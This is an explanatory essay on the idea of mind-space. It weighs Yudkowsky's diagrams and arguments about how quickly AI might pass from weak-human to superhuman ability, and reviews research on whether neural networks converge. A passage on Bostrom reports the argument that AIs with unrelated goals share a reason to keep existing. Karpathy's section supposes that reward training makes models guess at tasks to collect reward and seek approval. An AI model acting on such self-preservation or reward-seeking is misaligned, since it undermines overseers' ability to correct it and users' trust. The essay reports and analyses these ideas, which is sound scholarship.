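# The size of mind-space and the time AI takes to pass from human-level to superhuman

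## Two diagrams from 2008 and the claims they illustrate

Mind-space, or mind design space, is the set of all possible minds, arranged so that minds of similar design lie close together. Human minds occupy one part of it and animal minds another, and artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle lie almost anywhere. Writers on AI have used the idea to support two claims. The first is that possible minds vary enormously and that all human minds sit close together among them. The second is that AI will therefore pass quickly from the level of a weak human mind to that of the best, and then to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The second claim needs a separate argument, because a short distance between minds in this space doesn't by itself imply that AI will cross it quickly.

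Two diagrams did much to spread these claims. Both come from 2008 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported.

### The line from mouse to Einstein and beyond

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) draws several versions of a "scale of intelligence" as horizontal lines. The first shows the everyday view, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial because people deal socially only with other people, so the human extremes look like the extremes of intelligence itself. His replacement, the scale diagram, puts mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line continues to the right.

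In the accompanying text, Yudkowsky explains that he puts Einstein and the village idiot so close because they have the same brain parts (he lists the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum). He calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks" and holds that the chimp is much further off in brain design. One reader replied under the post that mice have all three parts too. The objection is fair, because a list of shared organs would put all mammals in one place. The long gap between chimp and human needs a finer measure of design, which the post does not supply.

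As examples of minds to the right of Einstein, Yudkowsky names a Jupiter Brain (a planet-sized computer) and several vast minds from science fiction novels. He admits that this is generalising from fiction, but he also has non-fictional reasons to think such minds are possible. Human brains evolved for hunting and for quarrelling over the meat, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that did nothing else for sixteen hours a day would have 5,760 of them a month, and no human comes near that. These points make it plausible that a mind could be more intelligent than Einstein, but the drawing leaves open how much more.

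The post also shows a rival scale, which spreads mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein evenly along a line, so that the human part takes up most of the labelled stretch. Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman, a fellow writer on the future of AI, with noticing that some academics who discuss enhanced humans seem to have this scale in mind. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference about smarter-than-human AI, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, looked at Yudkowsky's own scale diagram and told him it seemed wrong: "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky recalls being speechless, and attributes the disagreement to a cultural gap between people who grew up with the idea of Jupiter Brains (hypothetical planet-sized computers) and people who did not.

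Hofstadter's objection may have had a simpler basis, but Yudkowsky reports no reasons from him, so readers of the post had to guess. One suggested that Hofstadter thought the gap between Einstein and the village idiot was larger than the gap between the village idiot and a chimp, because chimps are fairly clever. In *Seq Rerun: My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter defended much the same spacing without mentioning Hofstadter, arguing that the diagram badly overstates how far humans are from other primates relative to how far they are from each other. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had treated Hofstadter unfairly. Two well-informed people disagreed about distances on the same line, but neither had said what the line measures, so we can't tell from the anecdote who was right.

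The scale diagram has no units. A commenter on the post asked whether Einstein was supposed to be 20% smarter than him, or three times, or ten times, and observed that any of these could be correct on some scale. Another remarked that Yudkowsky's line looked more logarithmic and the academics' line more linear. Suppose, for illustration, that a test of ability gives a chimp 10 points, a weak human 1,000 and Einstein 3,000. On a linear scale, where equal lengths represent equal differences, Einstein is about twice as far from the weak human as the weak human is from the chimp. On a logarithmic scale, where equal lengths represent equal ratios, he is only about a quarter as far. The same three scores can therefore produce something like Hofstadter's picture or something like Yudkowsky's, depending on the scale.

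The diagram also has no time axis. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an "AI arrow" creeping along the same scale. Later writing, including *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), has read the line as a forecast of AI's progress. But the moving arrow adds an assumption about speed that the diagram doesn't contain.

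### The dot in the sphere

The map diagram in Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) consists of nested regions. All humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than people but would still be recognisably people. A wider volume around the ellipse holds the posthuman minds, which are everything a transhuman might grow into. These regions all lie within a sphere of minds-in-general, which also includes possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, Yudkowsky's term for anything that reliably hits small targets among a huge number of possibilities. Natural selection is in this larger space, outside the sphere of minds.

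Yudkowsky drew the map as a warning against sentences that begin "AIs will", because AIs vary too much to share many traits. The map has no units either, and no time axis. The relative sizes of its regions are arbitrary, and it doesn't define which minds count as neighbours. The version in Yudkowsky's book chapter puts all humans in a tiny circle inside a small circle of all biological life, with the rest of the map outside. The mouse, the chimp and Einstein are close neighbours there, and the gap between chimp and human, so long on the scale diagram, nearly disappears. The two diagrams are consistent, because the chimp is close to humans relative to the range of all possible minds but far from them relative to the differences among humans. "Humans are close together" therefore doesn't specify a distance unless it includes a comparison.

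The map is even less directly relevant to time than the scale is, because the size of its human dot represents how similarly people are built, and it has no coordinate for performance. Even if the dot is as small as Yudkowsky draws it, an AI built very differently could equal a weak human at chess or law, and go on to beat the best human, while staying far outside the dot. The dot's size therefore doesn't show how long a machine would spend between the worst and best humans at a task.

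### Salamon's two scales

In a comment on the scale diagram under the post, Anna Salamon suggested that a graph of the mind-design effort needed to build a given intelligence might look very different from a graph of what that intelligence can accomplish in solving problems or producing technology. She thought the chimp was obviously much further from humans than humans are from each other on the effort graph, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. She found this less obvious on the accomplishment graph, especially if output is compared by absolute differences rather than ratios.

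Yudkowsky granted that these were different scales and that his spacing was less obvious for accomplishment, but he doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as the commenters supposed. Anyone can produce a steep climb from the village idiot to Einstein, he wrote, by picking a sufficiently biased measure, such as the number of times each has invented general relativity. He was writing about the "generator" that produces accomplishments rather than accomplishment itself. In his example, if two clones of Einstein had the same education up to the age of 23, and one was then locked in an asylum while the other did physics, history would rate the free one far higher, though the generator is the same in both. He also imagined a virus that killed so many clever people that the whole distribution of intelligence dropped by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still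 have physicists, who might have managed a McDonald's in the old world but had been considered bright since childhood in the new one.

The clone example shows that historical fame is a bad measure of a mind, but not that the generators of different people are nearly equal, since Yudkowsky stipulated that these two were the same. The virus story comes closer to the disputed point, but it is, as he called it, an intuition pump, and it gives readers who expect the new physicists to do much worse physics no reason to change their minds. Another problem is that we can observe a generator only through what it produces. It would be more sensible to compare minds on a stated task under equal conditions, which would remove the effect of the asylum and leave the size of the gap to be measured.

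The diagrams combine several quantities that came up in this exchange. Design distance is how much two minds differ in their internal architecture and parts. Performance distance is how much they differ in what they can do, and it depends heavily on the task. Another commenter under the post gave examples. In recognising objects and navigating, chimps are about level with humans, and even mice are not far behind. In language, Einstein and an ordinary person are close, and the chimp is well behind. In theoretical physics, Einstein is far ahead, and the ordinary person is down with the chimp and the mouse. All of these rankings are correct, so the human range is defined here as the distance between weak and best human performance on a stated task or scale.

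Development effort is the research, computing power and other resources needed to get from one level of AI to another. Salamon's effort graph relates it to design distance, and for evolution the two may well rise together. For an engineer, though, a short design distance can still take a lot of effort. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, illustrates this with a parable. You have a yard full of very similar cars, some of which do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl, and you are building a car that can't yet keep up with the slowest. Since the cars in the yard are so alike, you might expect yours to go fast soon after it starts to crawl. But perhaps the slow cars are rocket cars with a broken fuel tank. Fixing one takes an afternoon, because nearly all the design work for a fast car has already been done.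 Getting from the first crawling car to a rocket car took the world something like two centuries. A small difference between two finished designs is therefore a poor guide to the effort required of someone who has neither.

### Width, speed and time

Crossing time is the calendar time between AI's first matching weak human performance and its first exceeding the best human performance. It follows from two other quantities:

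crossing time = width of the human range ÷ speed of progress through it

Width and speed must be measured on the same scale. If speed varies, one cuts the range into thin slices, divides each slice's width by the speed there, and adds the results to get the total time.

This relation settles much of the dispute about which scale to use. If AI needs four years to get from 1,000 points to 3,000 on the invented scores, the width on a linear scale is 2,000 points and the average speed is 500 points a year. On a logarithmic scale (to base ten), the width is about 0.48 and the average speed about 0.12 a year, so the answer is still four years. Changing the scale changes how wide the human range looks, but not how long AI takes to cross it. A drawing in which the range looks tiny therefore supports a short crossing time only with a further premise, that AI moves through the human range about as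 fast, in the drawing's units, as it moved through the stretch before. That premise may be true, but the drawing does not show how fast AI moves.

AI could take longer to cross a narrow range of ability than a wide one if each point takes more effort. Suppose a chimp scores 30 on some scale, the weakest human 90 and the best human 96, and researchers supply 100 units of development effort a year. Below 90, each point takes 5 units, so AI gains 20 points a year and covers the 60 points from chimp to weakest human in three years. Above 90, each point takes 200 units, perhaps because the easy methods have run out. AI then gains half a point a year and needs twelve years to cross the 6-point human range, four times as long as it took to cover the previous 60 points.

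The case also shows where disagreements about speed come from. Speed is the effort supplied each year divided by the effort each point requires, and either can change. If investors had put in eight times as much once AI reached 90, the crossing would have taken a year and a half. Research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, would also shorten the crossing.

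Even when everyone agrees on the arithmetic, an AI may have no single crossing time, because it may be far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. People often call this uneven capability profile "jagged". Machines surpassed every human at three-digit multiplication long before they could hold a conversation. Such a system matches a weak human at different dates on different tasks, so it has a separate crossing time for each task, or one for a stated average of tasks, which depends on how the tasks are weighted.

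Crossing time overlaps with takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, but a crossing ends when AI beats the best human, while a takeoff continues past that point. Authors define the start and end of a takeoff differently, so a "fast takeoff" in one text may not be fast in another.

The length of a takeoff matters mainly because developers and governments need time to notice that a system behaves badly, test it and respond. If a careful round of testing takes six months and a new law takes two years, a ten-year takeoff leaves time for several attempts at both, and a one-month takeoff leaves time for neither. Yudkowsky concluded in his book chapter that if a sudden leap is possible, it is a mistake to put off work on safe AI until AI has arrived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, extends the point to politics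 ("intelligence explosion" is a common name for a fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability). It argues that agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives, and repairs to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

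## The view that possible minds vary far more than human ones

The idea of mapping minds is older than Yudkowsky's diagrams. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, urged researchers to study the many ways in which systems resemble each other and differ, instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without them. Later writers argued that the space of possible minds is enormous and that humans fill very little of it.

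### Many kinds of difference

The science writer Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman starts from familiar differences between adults and infants, between cultures, and between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice. He adds that two identical computers can also behave very differently if they run different programs. He wanted researchers first to survey what different minds can do, including internal acts such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, and then to try to explain those abilities. According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman thought virtual machines (computers that exist as software running on other computers) might help with this.

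Sloman expected the survey to reveal a space with "not two but many extremes" and many sharp breaks. A line has only two ends, so on his view a picture like the scale diagram leaves out most of that structure.

Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, later proposed coordinates for a space of this kind, with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have a numerical scale, some would only rank minds as weaker or stronger, and some would only record whether a mind has the ability. This is a sensible way to describe minds, but it makes the distance between them hard to define. If all we know is that one mind ranks above another at telling jokes, we can't add that gap to a difference in memory measured in bits.

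The space also contains much more than the minds we know. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Shanahan (2018) credits Sloman with the phrase and says the space includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Nobody has surveyed most of these, and Ball thinks the mapping has scarcely begun, so the claim that the space is vast rests on argument.

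### Shared brains and shared building blocks

Yudkowsky begins his argument in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* with the similarity of humans, which he attributes to sexual reproduction without explaining why. The standard evolutionary explanation is that a complex organ needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an organ needs 20 particular gene variants. If a child has an even chance of inheriting each, only about one child in a million gets the full set, so natural selection could hardly favour the organ. If the chance is 99%, about 82% of children do. A complex organ therefore evolves piece by piece, with each piece becoming nearly universal before others come to depend on it, and everyone ends up with the same complex organs.

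This reasoning limits how much people can differ in complex machinery, but it allows differences in the size of a part or in single genes that adjust how a part works. It doesn't show how much those differences affect performance. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) calls human minds a "small and fairly tight cluster" and compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we are used to judging people against other people. If their brains lay side by side, an observer might not be able to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. Bostrom adds in a footnote that small-looking differences can still profoundly affect how a brain functions. His comparison is good evidence that the two brains were similar in design, but it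 doesn't show that they performed about equally well.

Yudkowsky then argues that AI designs need not share the human architecture or any other single architecture. His example of what common ancestry can preserve is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that makes the chemical fuel of cells. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has hardly changed in two billion years, because a mutation in a gene that many other genes depend on tends to break them all. Humans and petunias both inherited it, but two AI designs need not have a common ancestor, so Yudkowsky suggests that they might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

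Phil Goetz, a commenter under the post, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this argument for it. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life builds very different things from the same set of Legos. He parodied the argument by saying that every English document contains the word "the", which has hardly changed since the 17th century, so any two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. That conclusion is absurd because *Hamlet* has much more in common with a Russian play than with a menu, whatever words it shares with the menu.

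One reader defended Yudkowsky by noting that evolution locks old parts in place while AI designers are free to replace them. This is a good reason to think AI designs can vary, but it doesn't answer Goetz, who denied that shared or unshared parts determine how similar two designs are. Another reader asked why two works from different cultures couldn't be as different as *Hamlet* and a menu, and was told that they could be but usually aren't. Yudkowsky wrote only that two AI designs "might" be so unlike, which is a claim about what is possible. How alike they usually are is a separate question, and the answer depends on what we compare. For example, a human shares far more molecular machinery with a petunia than with a chatbot, but is more like the chatbot in being able to discuss *Hamlet*.

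### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. He considers all minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less, which is 125 gigabytes, roughly the storage of a phone. A trillion bits can take 2^1,000,000,000,000 different values, a number about 301 billion digits long. He writes that every claim of the form "all minds do X" therefore has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while every claim of the form "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

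The count is an upper limit, because most strings of bits would not run as anything we'd call a mind. But even if only one string in 2^900,000,000,000 specified a mind, there would still be 2^100,000,000,000 possible minds.

A more serious problem is that a large number of cases doesn't guarantee an exception. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and none is divisible by two. Another commenter under the post made this objection using Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. None of the minds in Yudkowsky's set can do this either, so at least one claim is true of all of them. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument works for properties that correspond to a single bit of the specification, but is unconvincing for higher-level properties.

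Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by writing that the space contains a mind with *almost* any *logically consistent* property. So the numbers count against claims about all minds that rest only on familiarity, but they don't refute a claim backed by a proof or by a good explanation of why exceptions can't occur. For example, someone who expects every mind to get bored because every person does is generalizing from one small group without giving a reason why the rest should match it.

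Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, treats the idea more formally. He assumes materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, and takes it to imply that software could accurately simulate any animal or human mind. He then describes the space of minds as the set of programs that would show intelligence if run and given a real or virtual body. Since any program can be written as a string of ones and zeros, each mind corresponds to a whole number.

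He proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with a mind M whose favourite number is N, copying it, and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1. If knowing a single different fact is enough to make a different mind, the copy is a new mind, and the step can be repeated forever. The resulting set is infinite but countable, meaning that all minds could be put in a numbered list, because each is already a whole number. A second proof changes the design instead of the knowledge. It gives one mind a delay of one nanosecond after every step of computation, the next a delay of two nanoseconds, and so on.

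Both proofs work if one grants their assumptions, but the infinitely many minds they produce can be nearly identical. If M is a perfect simulation of Hannah Arendt, the first proof produces infinitely many Hannah Arendts with different favourite numbers, and the second produces infinitely many who think at different speeds. A line one centimetre long likewise contains infinitely many points. The proofs also need unlimited resources, because larger favourite numbers take more memory to store. With a fixed limit on memory, such as Yudkowsky's trillion bits, the number of minds is finite.

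Yampolskiy also calls the differences between humans trivial in the context of the full infinite spectrum of possible minds. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived are a negligible part of an infinite set, but so is any finite collection, including all the AI systems that anyone will ever build. The comparison would make those systems look just as alike as humans, however strange they were, so it can't show that humans are unusually alike.

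It is also hard to tell which numbers encode minds. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that tests each whole number in turn and keeps those that do. He notes that Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs, rules out a test that always gives the right answer. He gets around this by putting an arbitrary time limit on the test, but some minds would then presumably fail it because they are slow.

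### What "small" means depends on the measure

The claim that humans fill a small part of mind-space requires a measure, meaning a rule that assigns a size to each part. Many rules are possible, and they can give opposite answers. The tiny human dot in the map diagram, which the counting arguments seem to justify, therefore depends on the choice of rule.

Suppose, as a toy example, that there are only 1,004 possible minds. Four have a single simple goal and take 10-bit programs. The other 1,000 have a complicated mixture of values and take 20-bit programs. Real minds would need far longer programs. If every program counts once, a typical mind has complicated values. Now suppose that each extra bit halves a program's weight, so that the weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Theorists of prediction often weight hypotheses this way to give simpler ones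 more credit. Each 10-bit program now weighs 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so the four short programs together outweigh the other 1,000.

| Kind of mind | Number of programs | Length of each | Share if each counts once | Share if short programs weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple goal | 4 | 10 bits | 0.4% | 80% |
| Complicated values | 1,000 | 20 bits | 99.6% | 20% |

Both columns contain the same set of minds, but they imply different answers about what a typical possible mind wants, and nothing in the set makes either answer correct. Yampolskiy raises a similar choice when he compares listing minds by the size of the number that represents each with rating them by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce that number. He points out that nobody can calculate this length in general, so even someone who favors minds with shorter programs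 can't apply the rule exactly.

Counting programs also counts many minds more than once. If a trillion-bit program needs only half its bits, the other half can be filled with text that never runs. There are 2^500,000,000,000 ways to do this, and all the resulting programs behave identically. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued similarly that one could replace any circuit in a brain with a different algorithm that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If we care about what minds do, the variants in each case are all one mind. Behaviour may still vary enormously, but the number of programs is a poor estimate of how much.

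Even a natural-looking measure of mind-space can mislead, because humans could occupy a tiny share of the space and still vary widely in every ability. Suppose minds differ in 20 independent abilities, and humans cover a tenth of the possible range in each. The human share of the whole space is then a tenth to the 20th power, or one part in 10^20. But an AI improving at one of these abilities would still have to cover a tenth of the possible range to get from the weakest human to the best.

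None of these measures describes what people will build, either. In a comment under MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, stcredzero distinguished the practically boundless set of possible AIs from those that a near-term human civilisation could invent. A third measure could weight minds by how likely people are to build them.

### Goals, room above humans, and speed

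The vastness of mind-space is most useful as a warning against assuming that other minds resemble ours. Ball (2026) argues in *The Space of Possible Minds* that we must stop treating the human mind as the standard for all minds if we are to understand our own and imagine others. Bostrom borrows an example of the mistake from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women, as the artists assumed that even a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks AI could be stranger than such an alien, which evolved and so probably cares about food, injury or offspring. An AI's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

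From this, Bostrom develops the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so a brilliant planner could have a goal that we find pointless. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we like.

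Bostrom argues that we may be able to predict an AI's behaviour even if possible minds vary widely. One might predict it from what the AI's designers wanted, if they were competent, or from the human whose brain it copies. He also argues that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI that wants to count sand and an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi both have a reason to keep existing, because neither can do its work otherwise. The trillion-bit argument doesn't defeat this claim, because the claim is about many minds rather than all of them and Bostrom gives a reason for it.

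A vast mind-space could include minds more capable than any human, but its size alone doesn't prove that it does. Even an enormous set of minds can have an upper limit on capability, and the counting arguments don't rule out that most possible minds are less capable than a mouse. Better evidence comes from describing a particular mind that would do more than we can. If software can simulate a human brain, as Yampolskiy assumes, then a computer that ran the simulation ten times as fast as a living brain would let that person do ten years of thinking in one. This mind could do more than the original in the same amount of time, without any exotic design. How much more capable a mind could be is uncertain, since physics limits how much any machine can compute.

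The size of the space gives no reason to expect AI to reach such minds quickly. If developers had to search it blindly, its size would slow them down. Yampolskiy's procedure of testing one number after another would eventually find every mind. But even if the simplest mind worth having took only 300 bits, far fewer than anyone would expect, a computer testing a billion billion strings a second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds to get through all the strings of that length, compared with the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

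Developers copy designs that worked, measure the results and keep the improvements. Yampolskiy says that a mind improving itself in this way would very likely find many improvements at first and fewer in each later generation. That would slow progress, but he offers it as a separate guess and doesn't derive it from the number of possible minds. How fast AI moves through the human range depends on how developers search and how many better designs their methods can reach, and people who agree about the size of mind-space can disagree about both.

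## The view that the minds people build will fall in a small region

People don't choose AI designs at random from the set of all possible minds. In a 2012 comment, stcredzero treated the AIs that people could soon invent as a separate group, and remarked that a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a finite number of designs. But a small number of designs needn't be similar, and stcredzero allowed that a boundary drawn around them might enclose a large part of design space, much as a line joining Lima, Oslo and Perth encloses a large part of the Earth. The commenter also wondered how much these AIs would overlap with the minds that evolution can produce, and could think of no compelling argument either way.

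In 2023, when large language models (AI systems that learn mainly by predicting text) had just come into wide use, Quintin Pope and Jacob Cannell each argued that the AIs people build will be much closer to human minds than the number of possible designs suggests. Pope researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Cannell is an engineer with a long interest in neuroscience.

### Few working methods and mostly human data

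Pope was replying to a podcast in which Yudkowsky compared mind-space to a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope thinks the sphere is misleading, because real data with many dimensions almost never fills its space. For example, a photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static, and real photographs lie on thin, winding surfaces within it. Pope expects the powerful minds that people can build soon to lie on similarly thin surfaces in mind-space. If so, the volume of the whole space is a poor guide to how much two of those minds will differ.

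One of Pope's reasons is that few learning methods work well. He lists eleven alternatives that researchers have tried, such as networks that edit their own connections and simulated evolution of network designs, and says most perform poorly. He says the methods that succeed resemble the brain's. The system learns about its environment mostly by predicting it, and a smaller amount of training by reward then directs what it does. The people who developed these methods for language were mostly not trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that few good methods exist.

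Pope also argues that the method and the data together leave little room for variation. Researchers have trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network has nearly 30 million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because something that can vary in only a few ways can still vary a lot. A volume knob has one dimension and can run from silence to painful noise. The result also concerns one network learning one task, and Pope accepts that ordinary training, which adjusts all the numbers, is much less restricted.

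His point about data is stronger. Developers of language models need vast amounts of text, and in 2023 they got most of it from people, largely through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope infers that the models will resemble humans more than their learning methods alone would make them. He also concludes, nearly reversing the map diagram, that humans may be spread quite widely through the region of minds that people can build, because developers train their systems on similar collections of text while each person learns from different experiences.

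Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, calls the width of mind-space "completely irrelevant" and makes the argument about data more specific. Engineers can copy much of what a neural network does, without seeing its inner workings, by training a second network to reproduce its outputs from its inputs, a method called distillation. Cannell regards text on the internet as a partial record of the outputs of human brains, so training on it partly distils human minds. He says this led him to predict that language models would share our quirks, and he points out that the models of 2023 could write poems and code, struggled to multiply numbers and were susceptible to flattery.

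Commenters under the post disputed that similar outputs imply similar minds. One wrote that a system trained to predict text will often copy human errors, which doesn't mean that similar thinking produced them. A person might get a long multiplication wrong because she forgot to carry a digit, and a model might give the same wrong answer because it had seen that error in its training text. Modelling the writer's thoughts is one way to predict what she writes, but there may be others. Another commenter compared language models to a realistic painted statue and cited strings of characters that make some models behave in ways no human would. To copy human behaviour well enough, a model would also have to be accurate in situations that its training text doesn't cover, and these strings are evidence that the models of 2023 were not.

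In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell adds an argument that doesn't depend on text. He argues that evolution found similar general solutions to the problem of intelligence in several distant lineages, and that human researchers rediscovered them when they developed neural networks. If evolution and engineering both found these solutions, good designs may be rare, and other developers can expect to find the same ones. However, engineers knew about brains before they built neural networks, so their search wasn't fully independent of evolution's.

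### Different pressures on animals and language models

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. In *The Space of Minds* (2025), he describes animal intelligence as a single point or a little cloud in a large space, and argues that language models fall outside it because different pressures shaped them. Animals evolved to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, which gave them fear, anger and a drive for status. They also put much of their mental effort into understanding one another.

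A language model learns mostly by imitating human text. Developers then reward it for solving sets of problems, which Karpathy thinks makes it tend to guess what kind of task it faces in order to collect the reward. Companies also choose between versions by testing which brings more users back each day, and he thinks this produces models that seek approval. Evolution favoured general competence because an animal can die from failing at any of a wide range of tasks. Karpathy expects a language model's abilities to be more uneven, because it can survive failures such as miscounting the letters in a word.

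He concedes that language models are still rooted in animal intelligence, because they learn from things that humans made. He and Cannell therefore agree that imitation pulls models towards humans. They disagree about how much the later stages of training pull models away, and neither measures this. If developers devote a growing share of their effort to training by reward, Cannell's argument from distillation will explain less of the finished system.

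Cannell is also comparing language models with Yudkowsky's picture of AI as a random draw from a vast set of designs, while Karpathy is comparing them with animals. A language model could easily be more like a person than a random program is, but less like a person than a chimp is. Both comparisons would then be right, though Cannell would have overstated how human language models are.

### How researchers compare two networks

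Researchers have tried to measure whether the internal workings of AI systems are becoming more alike. When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, it produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which items have similar representations in each. They can't compare the lists from the two networks directly, because one list may have 1,000 numbers and the other 4,000, and the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other.

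A common measure of how similarly two networks represent things uses nearest neighbours. Suppose two networks process the same 1,024 pictures. For a picture of a red car, a researcher lists the ten pictures whose representations in the first network are closest to the car's, then does the same for the second network. If three pictures appear on both lists, the car's score is 3/10, or 0.3. The networks' score is the average over all the pictures. To compare an image network with a language network, the researcher gives one the pictures and the other their captions. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' whole patterns of similarity, and its result depends mostly on the broadest differences among the items.

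In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that AI systems are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. They compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that did badly. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, they also found that the better a language network was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of image networks.

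Their explanation is that each task a network must do rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can ignore shapes, but one that must also name animals can't. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so as developers build more general systems, the region those systems can fall in should shrink.

### Tests of the convergence claim

Two groups have since found that the evidence for convergence is weaker than it looked. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. CKA scores unrelated networks well above zero when their representations contain many numbers and the sample of pictures is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers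 each provide 900 chances for a high score by luck, and deeper networks provide more.

To correct for this, the group shuffled the items, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and recorded the scores that resulted. They then measured how far the real score exceeded a threshold that shuffled scores rarely pass:

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is about 0.14. The group applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the ability of the language network, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The nearest-neighbour scores kept a correlation of about 0.85. So better language networks agree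 more with image networks about which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their whole patterns of similarity are converging.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much the surviving agreement means. For one image network and one language network, they got a score of 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs, which means the two lists of ten neighbours shared 1.35 items on average. Chance would give about 0.01. With so few pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When the group enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. Given a car, for example, the image network could now find another in the same pose, while the language network found a caption about the same model.

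The two kinds of network still agreed on broad categories. The score stayed stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, which suggests that both the original study and Gröger and colleagues had measured agreement at this coarse level. Koepke and colleagues also tested recent language networks and found that their match with image networks no longer rose in step with their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on the two measures of language skill from the original study.

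Networks trained on the same kind of data agreed far more, with neighbour scores that stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Six language networks given long descriptions of pictures ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These results fit Pope's emphasis on data better than the idea that every capable system approaches a single picture of reality. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicts between studies to the different standards of similarity that researchers apply. They also find that the training procedure and its objective determine which of those standards separately trained networks reliably meet.

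Shared engineering also explains some of the likeness. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and reports an average similarity score, measured by CKA, of 0.612 after training. Untrained models, whose parameters were random, scored 0.864. Chance can inflate CKA, so the exact values should be treated with caution, but on this measure training made the models less alike. Their initial likeness came from the transformer, the network design they all use. This supports the view that AIs will fall in a small region for as long as developers keep using transformers. It gives less support to the claim that any capable AI would have to be similar, because developers could adopt another design.

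### Similar answers and similar mistakes

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that two models may represent words similarly and still reason differently, so researchers also compare models' answers. Mistakes are more informative than correct answers, because any two good models will agree on most of an easy test simply by being right. If two models guess among three wrong options, they will choose the same one a third of the time, so agreement well above that needs an explanation other than chance.

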